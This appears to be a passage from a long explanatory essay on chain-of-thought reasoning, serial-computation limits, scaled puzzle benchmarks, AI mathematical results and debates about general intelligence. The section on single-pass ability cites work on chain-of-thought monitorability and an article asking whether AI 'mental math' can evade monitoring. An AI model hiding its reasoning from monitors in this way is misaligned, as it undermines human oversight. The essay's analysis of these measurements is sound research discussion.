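Shuffling the individual tokens hurt performance as much as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B scored zero on AIME and 33 per cent on MATH-500, although 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that shuffling destroys information. A long solution contains many numbers, and little shows which one is the answer once they are separated from the words around them. The team's analysis of the small models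 supports this explanation, since for A₅ the shuffled tokens reveal the answer only if the number of times the chain repeats it is more than double the number of items in the list.

### Why the ceiling for mathematics is unknown

A₅ has a known ceiling because its problems form a series in which only the length changes, and because theorists have tied its difficulty to a standard conjecture. Neither is true of a mathematics test. MATH-500 is a fixed set of questions, so a table of 500 stored answers would score 100 per cent in a single pass. The definition by He and colleagues avoids the problem of stored answers by fixing the circuit's depth and the growth of its size before the inputs become long. It therefore cannot be applied to a test without longer versions of its questions.

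Even with an endless supply of competition problems, theorists would need to prove what share of them no fixed-depth circuit can solve. This would be hard because the problems mix arithmetic, algebra, recall of known theorems and the search for a useful idea. Some long solutions also have short alternatives. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a person can perform 999 additions or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. The length of a chain shows how many steps the model took, but a shallower method may exist.

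The 82-point drop on AIME therefore shows that Qwen3-32B depended heavily on its chain of thought. The share of AIME problems that require a chain of thought could be smaller than 82 per cent, because another model, or the same model after training to answer directly, might solve more of them without one.

### Which questions benefit from written steps

A less drastic method is to ask a model to answer directly and then to write out its steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared the two on five standard tests, using three open models that do not reason at length unless prompted. Direct answers could use at most 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on the programming test. Answers with written steps could use up to 2,048. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with written steps.

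| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

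Written steps raised scores by 54 to 68 points in mathematics and by less than 5 points on the two tests of mostly factual knowledge. Accuracy on direct answers fell steadily as questions required more steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed. Kurtulush cites a 2025 study in which Sprague and colleagues analysed more than 100 papers and found a similar division. On MMLU, 95 per cent of the gain from written steps came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

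The programming results do not follow this pattern. Written steps helped the largest model but lowered the smallest model's score by almost 29 points. Limited computing power cannot explain the drop, because the same model wrote better programs with fewer tokens. The comparison is also less clean than the others because a program is many tokens long, and the model can read the first lines while it writes the rest.

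Kurtulush registered hypotheses in advance that linked the benefit of written steps to the amount of serial computation in each test, though some results for one model were already known. The classification of individual questions by type of computation is rough, and a check by another language model showed only weak agreement with it (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The score on science questions may be high partly because the questions appeared in the training data.

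The theory does not directly support these scores. Chen and colleagues' theorem motivated the study, but Kurtulush accepts that it does not apply at realistic lengths and treats it as a guide to what might be difficult. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so solving them does not require unlimited serial steps.

An older experiment that Kurtulush describes avoids one weakness of both prompting and erasing, because it trained a model specifically to answer without writing out steps. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on GSM8K. It solved 20.6 per cent of the problems when trained to write out the steps and 5.2 per cent when trained to give only the answer. The written steps still made a large difference.

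### How much frontier models do in one pass

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested stronger models on easy mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. He estimated how long each problem would take a person and used these estimates to find a model's *time horizon*, the length of problem, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had introduced this measure for longer tasks that models perform as agents. When answering immediately, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

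Greenblatt got the human times by asking Opus 4.5 itself, this time with reasoning, to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to Greenblatt, but if they were all double the true times, the true horizon would be half the estimated one. Such an error would matter less for comparisons between models on the same problems, because it would change all their horizons by the same factor.

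According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute had found by December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models the institute had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

### Why one-pass ability can keep rising

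These gains are compatible with the proof that one pass stays within TC0. The proof concerns a single model given ever longer inputs, so each new model can handle longer inputs than the last before it fails, while all of them stay within the same bound. For example, among the small networks trained on A₅, those with more layers could follow longer lists.

Extra layers probably explain only part of the progress at the frontier, because opaque serial depth, the measure that Sheffield and colleagues refined, has grown slowly. Models can also improve by making better use of the layers they have. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that reasoning without written steps improves as a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, falls. Some changes in architecture helped too. Better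 training could raise one-pass ability without adding layers if earlier models performed well below what their designs allowed. The comparisons between trained models and known solutions suggest that such shortfalls are common.

Human working time is also a poor measure of serial depth. A person who checks whether any of fifty numbers divides another number does the divisions one at a time. A transformer can do them in parallel, so a task that takes a person a long time may require few sequential steps from the model. A model that has learned a relevant theorem can skip a derivation that would take a student many minutes.

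Parallel computation may also explain why Greenblatt's models could solve longer problems when the prompt repeated the question or added filler tokens. Filler contains no intermediate results, but each extra token gives the model another position to compute at. According to He and colleagues, this adds width but not depth, so it can help only with work that a model can do in parallel. Filler gave no benefit on A₅, where the work is believed to be serial.

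A single model would conflict with the bound only if it kept its accuracy on a task such as A₅ for lists of any length, without writing out intermediate steps. Even then, the explanation might be that TC0 equals NC1. Scores on competition mathematics cannot provide evidence of such a conflict, because a problem that takes a student 40 minutes is not simply a longer version of one that takes 6 minutes.

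## Tests of the strongest models on scaled puzzles and real work

A puzzle such as the cup problem can be made any size, unlike a fixed set of competition questions. Researchers can therefore let a model write out its steps on larger and larger versions and find the size at which the model starts to fail. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faith and Fate* with long multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a network that links every intermediate value to the values it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6, which gives 343. With more digits, the network gets wider and its chains of dependent steps get longer.

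Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and that its accuracy approached zero as the problems grew. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. Wrong answers were often partly right because the models had learned patterns such as the last digit of a product depending only on the last digits of the two numbers.

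Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data, and that telling a model to work step by step could not fix this. They drew this broad conclusion from only three OpenAI models, all older than the models trained specifically to reason at length.

### Apple's four puzzles

At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, ran similar tests on models with that training, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles:

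- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. There is one spare peg, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, two groups of *n* pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
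- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, yet Claude went wrong after about four. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also wrote less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of its token budget left.

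Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so their main difficulty was carrying out the steps rather than finding the method.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across, but the graders counted every attempt at them as a failure. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the graders accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

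Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Claude's limit of 64,000, but one for 13 disks takes about 82,000. Failures at 13 disks or more therefore reveal little about reasoning. However, a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen argues that they stopped before they had to, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain answers that break off, but not wrong moves near the start, such as those Claude made within the first 50 moves of the 12-disk puzzle, or the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which has a short solution.

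When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and this program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data. Even so, someone who needs the list of moves can get it by running a program written by a model that cannot reliably write the list itself.

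### How small errors add up

Even a model that knows the right method makes occasional mistakes, and these add up over a long task, as in the earlier example of 1,000 swaps. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
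| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that makes errors one-tenth as often can complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 1,000-step task from 37 to 90 per cent.

Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even if the model is equally good at every step. With 99 per cent accuracy per move, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 8 per cent with eight, and about three times in 100,000 with ten. But constant accuracy per move does not explain all of Apple's results. If it were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of disks, whereas Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

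These figures also assume that mistakes go uncaught. Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, and a checker catches 99 out of 100 wrong steps and makes the model redo them. Then about one step in 100,000 is still wrong, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. The checker can be a program, another model or the same model rereading its work, as long as it does not tend to miss the errors the model makes.

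A single mistake matters less in some tasks than in others. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player can reach the goal from any legal arrangement of the disks, and Apple's graders accepted solutions that were longer than necessary. So a legal but wasteful move is harmless if the model keeps track of where the disks are. In the cup problem, one wrong swap usually makes the final order wrong unless the model corrects it.

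### A million moves without a mistake

The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model without special training in long reasoning. For each move, a program made a new call to the model with the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, which the program passed to the next call.

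Each call starts afresh, so the model's input never includes a long record of earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, calls this technique *atomic decomposition* and notes that it keeps errors in the model's earlier output from leading to more errors.

The program also made the model vote. It asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer then wins with probability

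1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With 99 per cent accuracy per vote and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. Over the whole puzzle, that gives a 34 per cent chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four raises the chance to 99 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move. Without voting, even a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of finishing without a mistake.

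Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, since GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on only about one move in 1,000 when its answers were short. The program discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. The filtering mattered because voting works poorly when the model repeats a mistake. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. One difficult move took 18 rounds of voting.

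The system did far more than the model could do alone, but the model contributed only part of the solution. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the program divided up the task, stored the arrangement and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues designed the test this way to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Their method requires someone to break the task into steps small enough that the model's most likely answer to each is correct. This is easy for a puzzle with a known algorithm, but it may be most of the work in a research project.

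### When a tool works better than more reasoning

A developer can let a model write and run a program instead of having it carry out every step itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared the two approaches on puzzles in which a model must find a series of operations that turns one arrangement into another. Across twelve models, accuracy was 17 to 42 per cent with written reasoning alone and 76 to 94 per cent with tools. An ordinary search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second.

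Unaided reasoning fell below 50 per cent accuracy once the shortest solution reached somewhere between 19 and 31 operations. GPT-4o, an older model, was right 78 per cent of the time at 10 operations, 34 per cent at 30 and less than 10 per cent beyond 50. Guo and colleagues attribute this to an error rate at each step that rises as the chain gets longer, because attention gets worse at picking out the current state as the text grows. An error rate that starts at about 2 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each step closely fits GPT-4o's figures. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent, accuracy at 30 operations would be about 55 per cent instead of 34.

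Training a model on reasoning of the ideal length improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence of a ceiling set by the architecture. The evidence for this ceiling is weak, because they estimated the rising error rate from overall accuracy instead of measuring it step by step, and the spreading of attention they did measure would account for only about a ninth of the rise. Lee's test also counts against a general limit of about 30 steps, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 1,000 room swaps correctly in all five documents. However, Lee's model was newer and only had to follow a given list, whereas Guo and colleagues' models had to find the operations themselves.

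The advice to use a tool holds whatever causes the errors. A program is better when the rules are exact and the model can write the current state as data. The model still has to translate the question into code, and if it misunderstands the question, the program will run correctly but solve the wrong problem. Guo and colleagues do not expect the same benefit for summaries or creative writing, which have no single correct state to track, or for arithmetic problems with only a few steps.

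*LongCoT* (2026) tests long reasoning on 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps and tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Frontier models can do each step on its own. When the test came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8 per cent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1 per cent. These low scores are compatible with high accuracy on each step. If a problem had 1,000 steps and any mistake ruined the answer, a model that got 99.77 per cent of steps right would solve it only 10 per cent of the time.

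OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, and scores on difficult tests have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a still later model, gives a score of 98 per cent. The early *LongCoT* scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

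### An open problem solved in five pages

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. A linear transformation moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An *invariant subspace* is a space within it, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the transformation maps into itself. In a complex space of finite dimension greater than one, every linear transformation has an invariant line. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

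Mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace. It is the limit of a sequence of simpler transformations, each built around a larger finite block than the last.

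Claude built on a result that OpenAI had published in October about *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which are invariant under both the transformation itself and every transformation that commutes with it. (Two transformations commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) Claude read a construction from that work on 5 November, and an internal Anthropic research model found the proof on 14 November.

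OpenAI's construction separates its blocks with projections that commute with the transformation. The range of such a projection is an invariant subspace, so the construction could not settle the older question. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a person has to. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reran the proof in three separate checkers, traced the definitions and confirmed that the statement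 concerns Hilbert spaces. The type of space matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for the broader class of Banach spaces.

Another such result came in July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials can be reversed if its derivatives meet a simple condition. A counterexample may be very hard to find, but it takes only algebra to check that the map meets the condition and sends two different points to the same place.

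### Ordinary work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. OpenAI's announcement had described GPT-6 Astra as handling "the most demanding professional work".

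In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a further round in November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

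The best model averaged 82 per cent, so it did much of what the graders wanted, and an employee might need only to correct and finish its work. The models failed every task partly because of where Epoch set the threshold. That threshold reflects one research organisation's standard, and companies with more routine work might accept more of the output. Still, a manager could not have handed over any of these tasks completely to any of the six models.

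### Work that is easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, for example, but experienced people may disagree about whether a research plan is good, and the plan's faults may appear only months later.

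Reliable checking makes rare successes useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. Research plans have no such checker, so somebody has to read all 3,000. The model cannot do this if, as Hong found, it rates its own work above better work. Automatic checks also let developers reward correct answers during training without paying experts to grade each one.

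Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. High scores may therefore come from the kind of work that models do best.

But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation. A short program can check a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, yet the models of 2025 still failed at it. Newer models' strengths differ even between subjects with good automatic checks. Epoch's Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the one for software engineering. Epoch's office tasks also draw on things an employee would know, such as what colleagues have already tried and what readers will care about, whereas a mathematical problem usually comes with a complete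 statement.

### What one success or one failure proves

A new proof is better evidence of ability than a high score on an old test, because the model could not have memorised an answer that nobody had. The invariant subspace proof shows that a system with access to OpenAI's construction could find a new idea and turn it into a complete proof. It does not give a success rate, since researchers rarely publish failed attempts at other open problems. It is also weak evidence about planning a project or designing a graphic, because those tasks have no equivalent of Lean to check the work.

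A model that fails an easy problem cannot solve everything that people find easy, but it may still solve some harder problems, because what is difficult for people is not always difficult for models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but could not finish a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

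A failure is also evidence only about the system tested. Models that could not list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi could write a program that listed them, and a weaker model solved a far larger version with voting. Evidence of a lasting inability has to include attempts with tools, checking and a generous budget. Epoch's tests come closer to this than Apple's because the models could use tools and look up information.

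## What counts as evidence that an AI system is general

The idea that command of language is a sign of generality is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that one advantage of questions and answers is that they can cover almost any field of human activity.

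That remark concerns what the judge can ask. The machine still has to answer well, and in Turing's sample conversation the respondent fulfils only one of three requests, although all three fit the format. It declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it takes half a minute and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. (Turing may have meant this as a convincingly human mistake.) It does find checkmate in a simple chess position.

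### From a common format to a general solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. According to *GPS*, a chapter in Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming, the program was meant to solve any problem, given a suitable description. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

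A problem description for GPS had four parts: a starting object, a goal object, operators that change objects, and a table of which operators reduce which kinds of difference. The program found a difference between the current object and the goal, looked up an operator that reduces it, and applied it. If it couldn't apply the operator yet, it first worked on making the operator applicable. *General Problem Solver*, a summary on a website about instructional design, gives an example from logic, turning "*R* and (if not *P*, then *Q*)" into "(*Q* or *P*) and *R*". One operator swaps the sides of the "and", another replaces "if not *P*, then *Q*" with "*P* or *Q*", and a third swaps the sides of the "or".

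The General Problem Solver (GPS) worked on theorems in logic and geometry, word puzzles and chess, but only on well-defined problems. "Which swaps turn ABCDE into BECDA?" fits its format, with the orders of the letters as objects and the swaps as operators. "How should the town reduce traffic?" does not, because nobody can list the operators or say exactly what counts as reaching the goal. Even for a puzzle, a person had to write the operators and the table showing which differences each one could reduce, which can be much of the work of solving it.

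Ordinary language makes this translation unnecessary. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, recast ten language tasks as questions about a passage of text. They trained one network on all ten, with no parts reserved for any task, and compared it with networks of the same design that each learned one task. Each task has its own scoring method, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

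| Task | Trained on this task only | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Translating English into German | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Finding kinds of relation absent from training | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 52.4 | 48.4 |

The format is the same throughout, so it cannot explain why joint training almost halved the translation score and more than doubled the score for relations. But a shared format did make some transfer possible. Without further training, the joint network was right 62 per cent of the time on a new collection of sentence pairs, though it had practised the same task on other sentences. Guessing among the three labels would be right about 33 per cent of the time. The network also still worked when the researchers replaced the labels "positive"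 and "negative" with "happy" and "angry".

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, framed every task as taking text as input and producing text as output. Their model, T5, receives "translate English to German: That is good." and returns "Das ist gut." It even rates how similar two sentences are by producing text such as "2.6". This let them use one training procedure for every task, although they still adjusted separate copies of the weights for different tests.

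Raffel and colleagues also trained the same design, in the same format, without first training it on web text. It scored 50.3 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 80.9 for the version trained on web text first. The format was the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference. The format also does not guarantee a sensible reply. A model could answer "hamburger" when the only permitted labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Raffel and colleagues would have counted such an answer as wrong, but none of their models gave one.

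### Whether language brings everything else with it

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws the inference from language to generality most directly. "We got AGI [artificial general intelligence] when we started to have language," he argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), a Scientific American article. On this view, generality is separate from the level of intelligence, so a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

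Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The term borrows "complete" from complexity theory and suggests that every other task can be converted into predicting text. The comparison works for perfect prediction. If a correct text lists 1,000 cup swaps and continues with "so the final order is", a system that always predicts the next word correctly can solve the cup problem.

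Real models predict imperfectly, though. Passages whose next word depends on a long calculation are rare in ordinary text, so a model can get most of them wrong with little effect on its average error. The argument gives a good reason why training on language could produce broad ability, but researchers still have to measure how much it produced. As evidence of such ability, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed in a 2023 essay to tasks that models could do without being directly trained to do them.

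Other researchers in Musser's article have stricter standards. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and Ben Goertzel finds that OpenAI's Astra does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster. Efficient learning and originality are reasonable to want, but a system could lack both and still solve a very wide range of problems.

### A presumption in European law

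The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler criterion. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

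The Commission explains that developers typically use this much computation to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, and that these kinds of output allow a model to generate content flexibly across many tasks. Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold may still fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality. This might apply to a model that outputs text but only transcribes speech. A model below the threshold may still qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

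Under this criterion, format alone is not enough. The standard T5 model in the experiments above had 220 million weights and trained on about 34 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly two thousand times below the threshold of 10²³. The Commission in effect uses computation as a stand-in for ability, but a badly run training project can use 10²³ operations without producing a capable model. A rule for when companies must file documents can tolerate such errors because it has exceptions. To decide whether an exception applies, someone has to find out which tasks the model performs competently.

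### The argument from breadth of performance

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's large language models have general intelligence. Their comment in Nature informally defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth (abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area). They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, because people count as generally intelligent without most of these.

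Chen, Belkin and colleagues divide the evidence into three levels and conclude that the best models have reached the first two. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve.

Their case rests largely on the claim that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Nor do they think that inventing facts disqualifies a model, since people have false memories too. Of the five properties, this argument relies mainly on reliable success, which makes it much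 stronger than an argument from the ability to accept any question.

It is hard to infer from success on the tasks tested that a system can do "almost all" tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence under new conditions. They say high scores on standard tests are weak evidence of this because developers increasingly train models on those tests or on similar material. They also warn against reading too much into correct behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among new pictures, but we don't conclude from this that pigeons reason flexibly about other things. In one comparison, language models often rated news sources as people did, but they stayed confident where people withheld judgment because there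 was little evidence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted proofs of some open problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems were merely obscure. Claude's work on the invariant subspace problem has since weakened this part of their reply, because that problem was not obscure. Claude built on an earlier construction, but mathematicians do that too. Their doubts about dependability have held up better, since none of the leading models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of its office tasks.

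In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to the demand for equal treatment. Vannacci argues that nobody can fully explain human thought, whereas a language model's behaviour can be explained by its known mechanism, statistical prediction of tokens, without appeal to intelligence. This bears on whether the word "intelligence" fits, but it does not help determine which problems a model can solve, because a model that solves the cup problem and one that fails at it both predict tokens.

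The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a related objection in the comments on Daily Nous, that a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. For the narrower question of problem-solving, this is a reason to vary the size of the problems, because a table that covers every list of twenty swaps still fails on a list of twenty-one. Daniel Story, also in the comments, notices that Chen, Belkin and colleagues shift their definition. They measure intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias to require tasks that involve a body.

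### Whether anything is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the idea of general intelligence. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only imagine it to be general. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search through many lines of play.

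Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and *foundation models* (large models trained on broad data) are "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he finds it more remarkable that people invented the game at all.

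This reply combines a claim about computing with a claim about learning. The first concerns expressivity, and the proofs about written steps support it, apart from the limits of memory. But universality is easy to achieve, since even networks with random weights have it when their inputs and outputs are suitably encoded. It therefore cannot explain why a brain is more general than a rule table with 30 entries.

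The claim about learning is false if it means that one learner can learn every computable function from examples. E. Mark Gold proved this in the 1960s. A learner sees the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, and after each one guesses a program for *f*. It learns *f* if it eventually settles on a correct program. Any list of values seen so far can continue with zeros forever or with ones forever. These are different functions, so if the learner keeps its current guess in both cases, it is wrong about at least one. If it changes its guess along one of them, the same argument applies to the longer list ending at that point. Either the learner fails on one of these continuations, or repeating the process forever produces a computable function on which the learner never settles.

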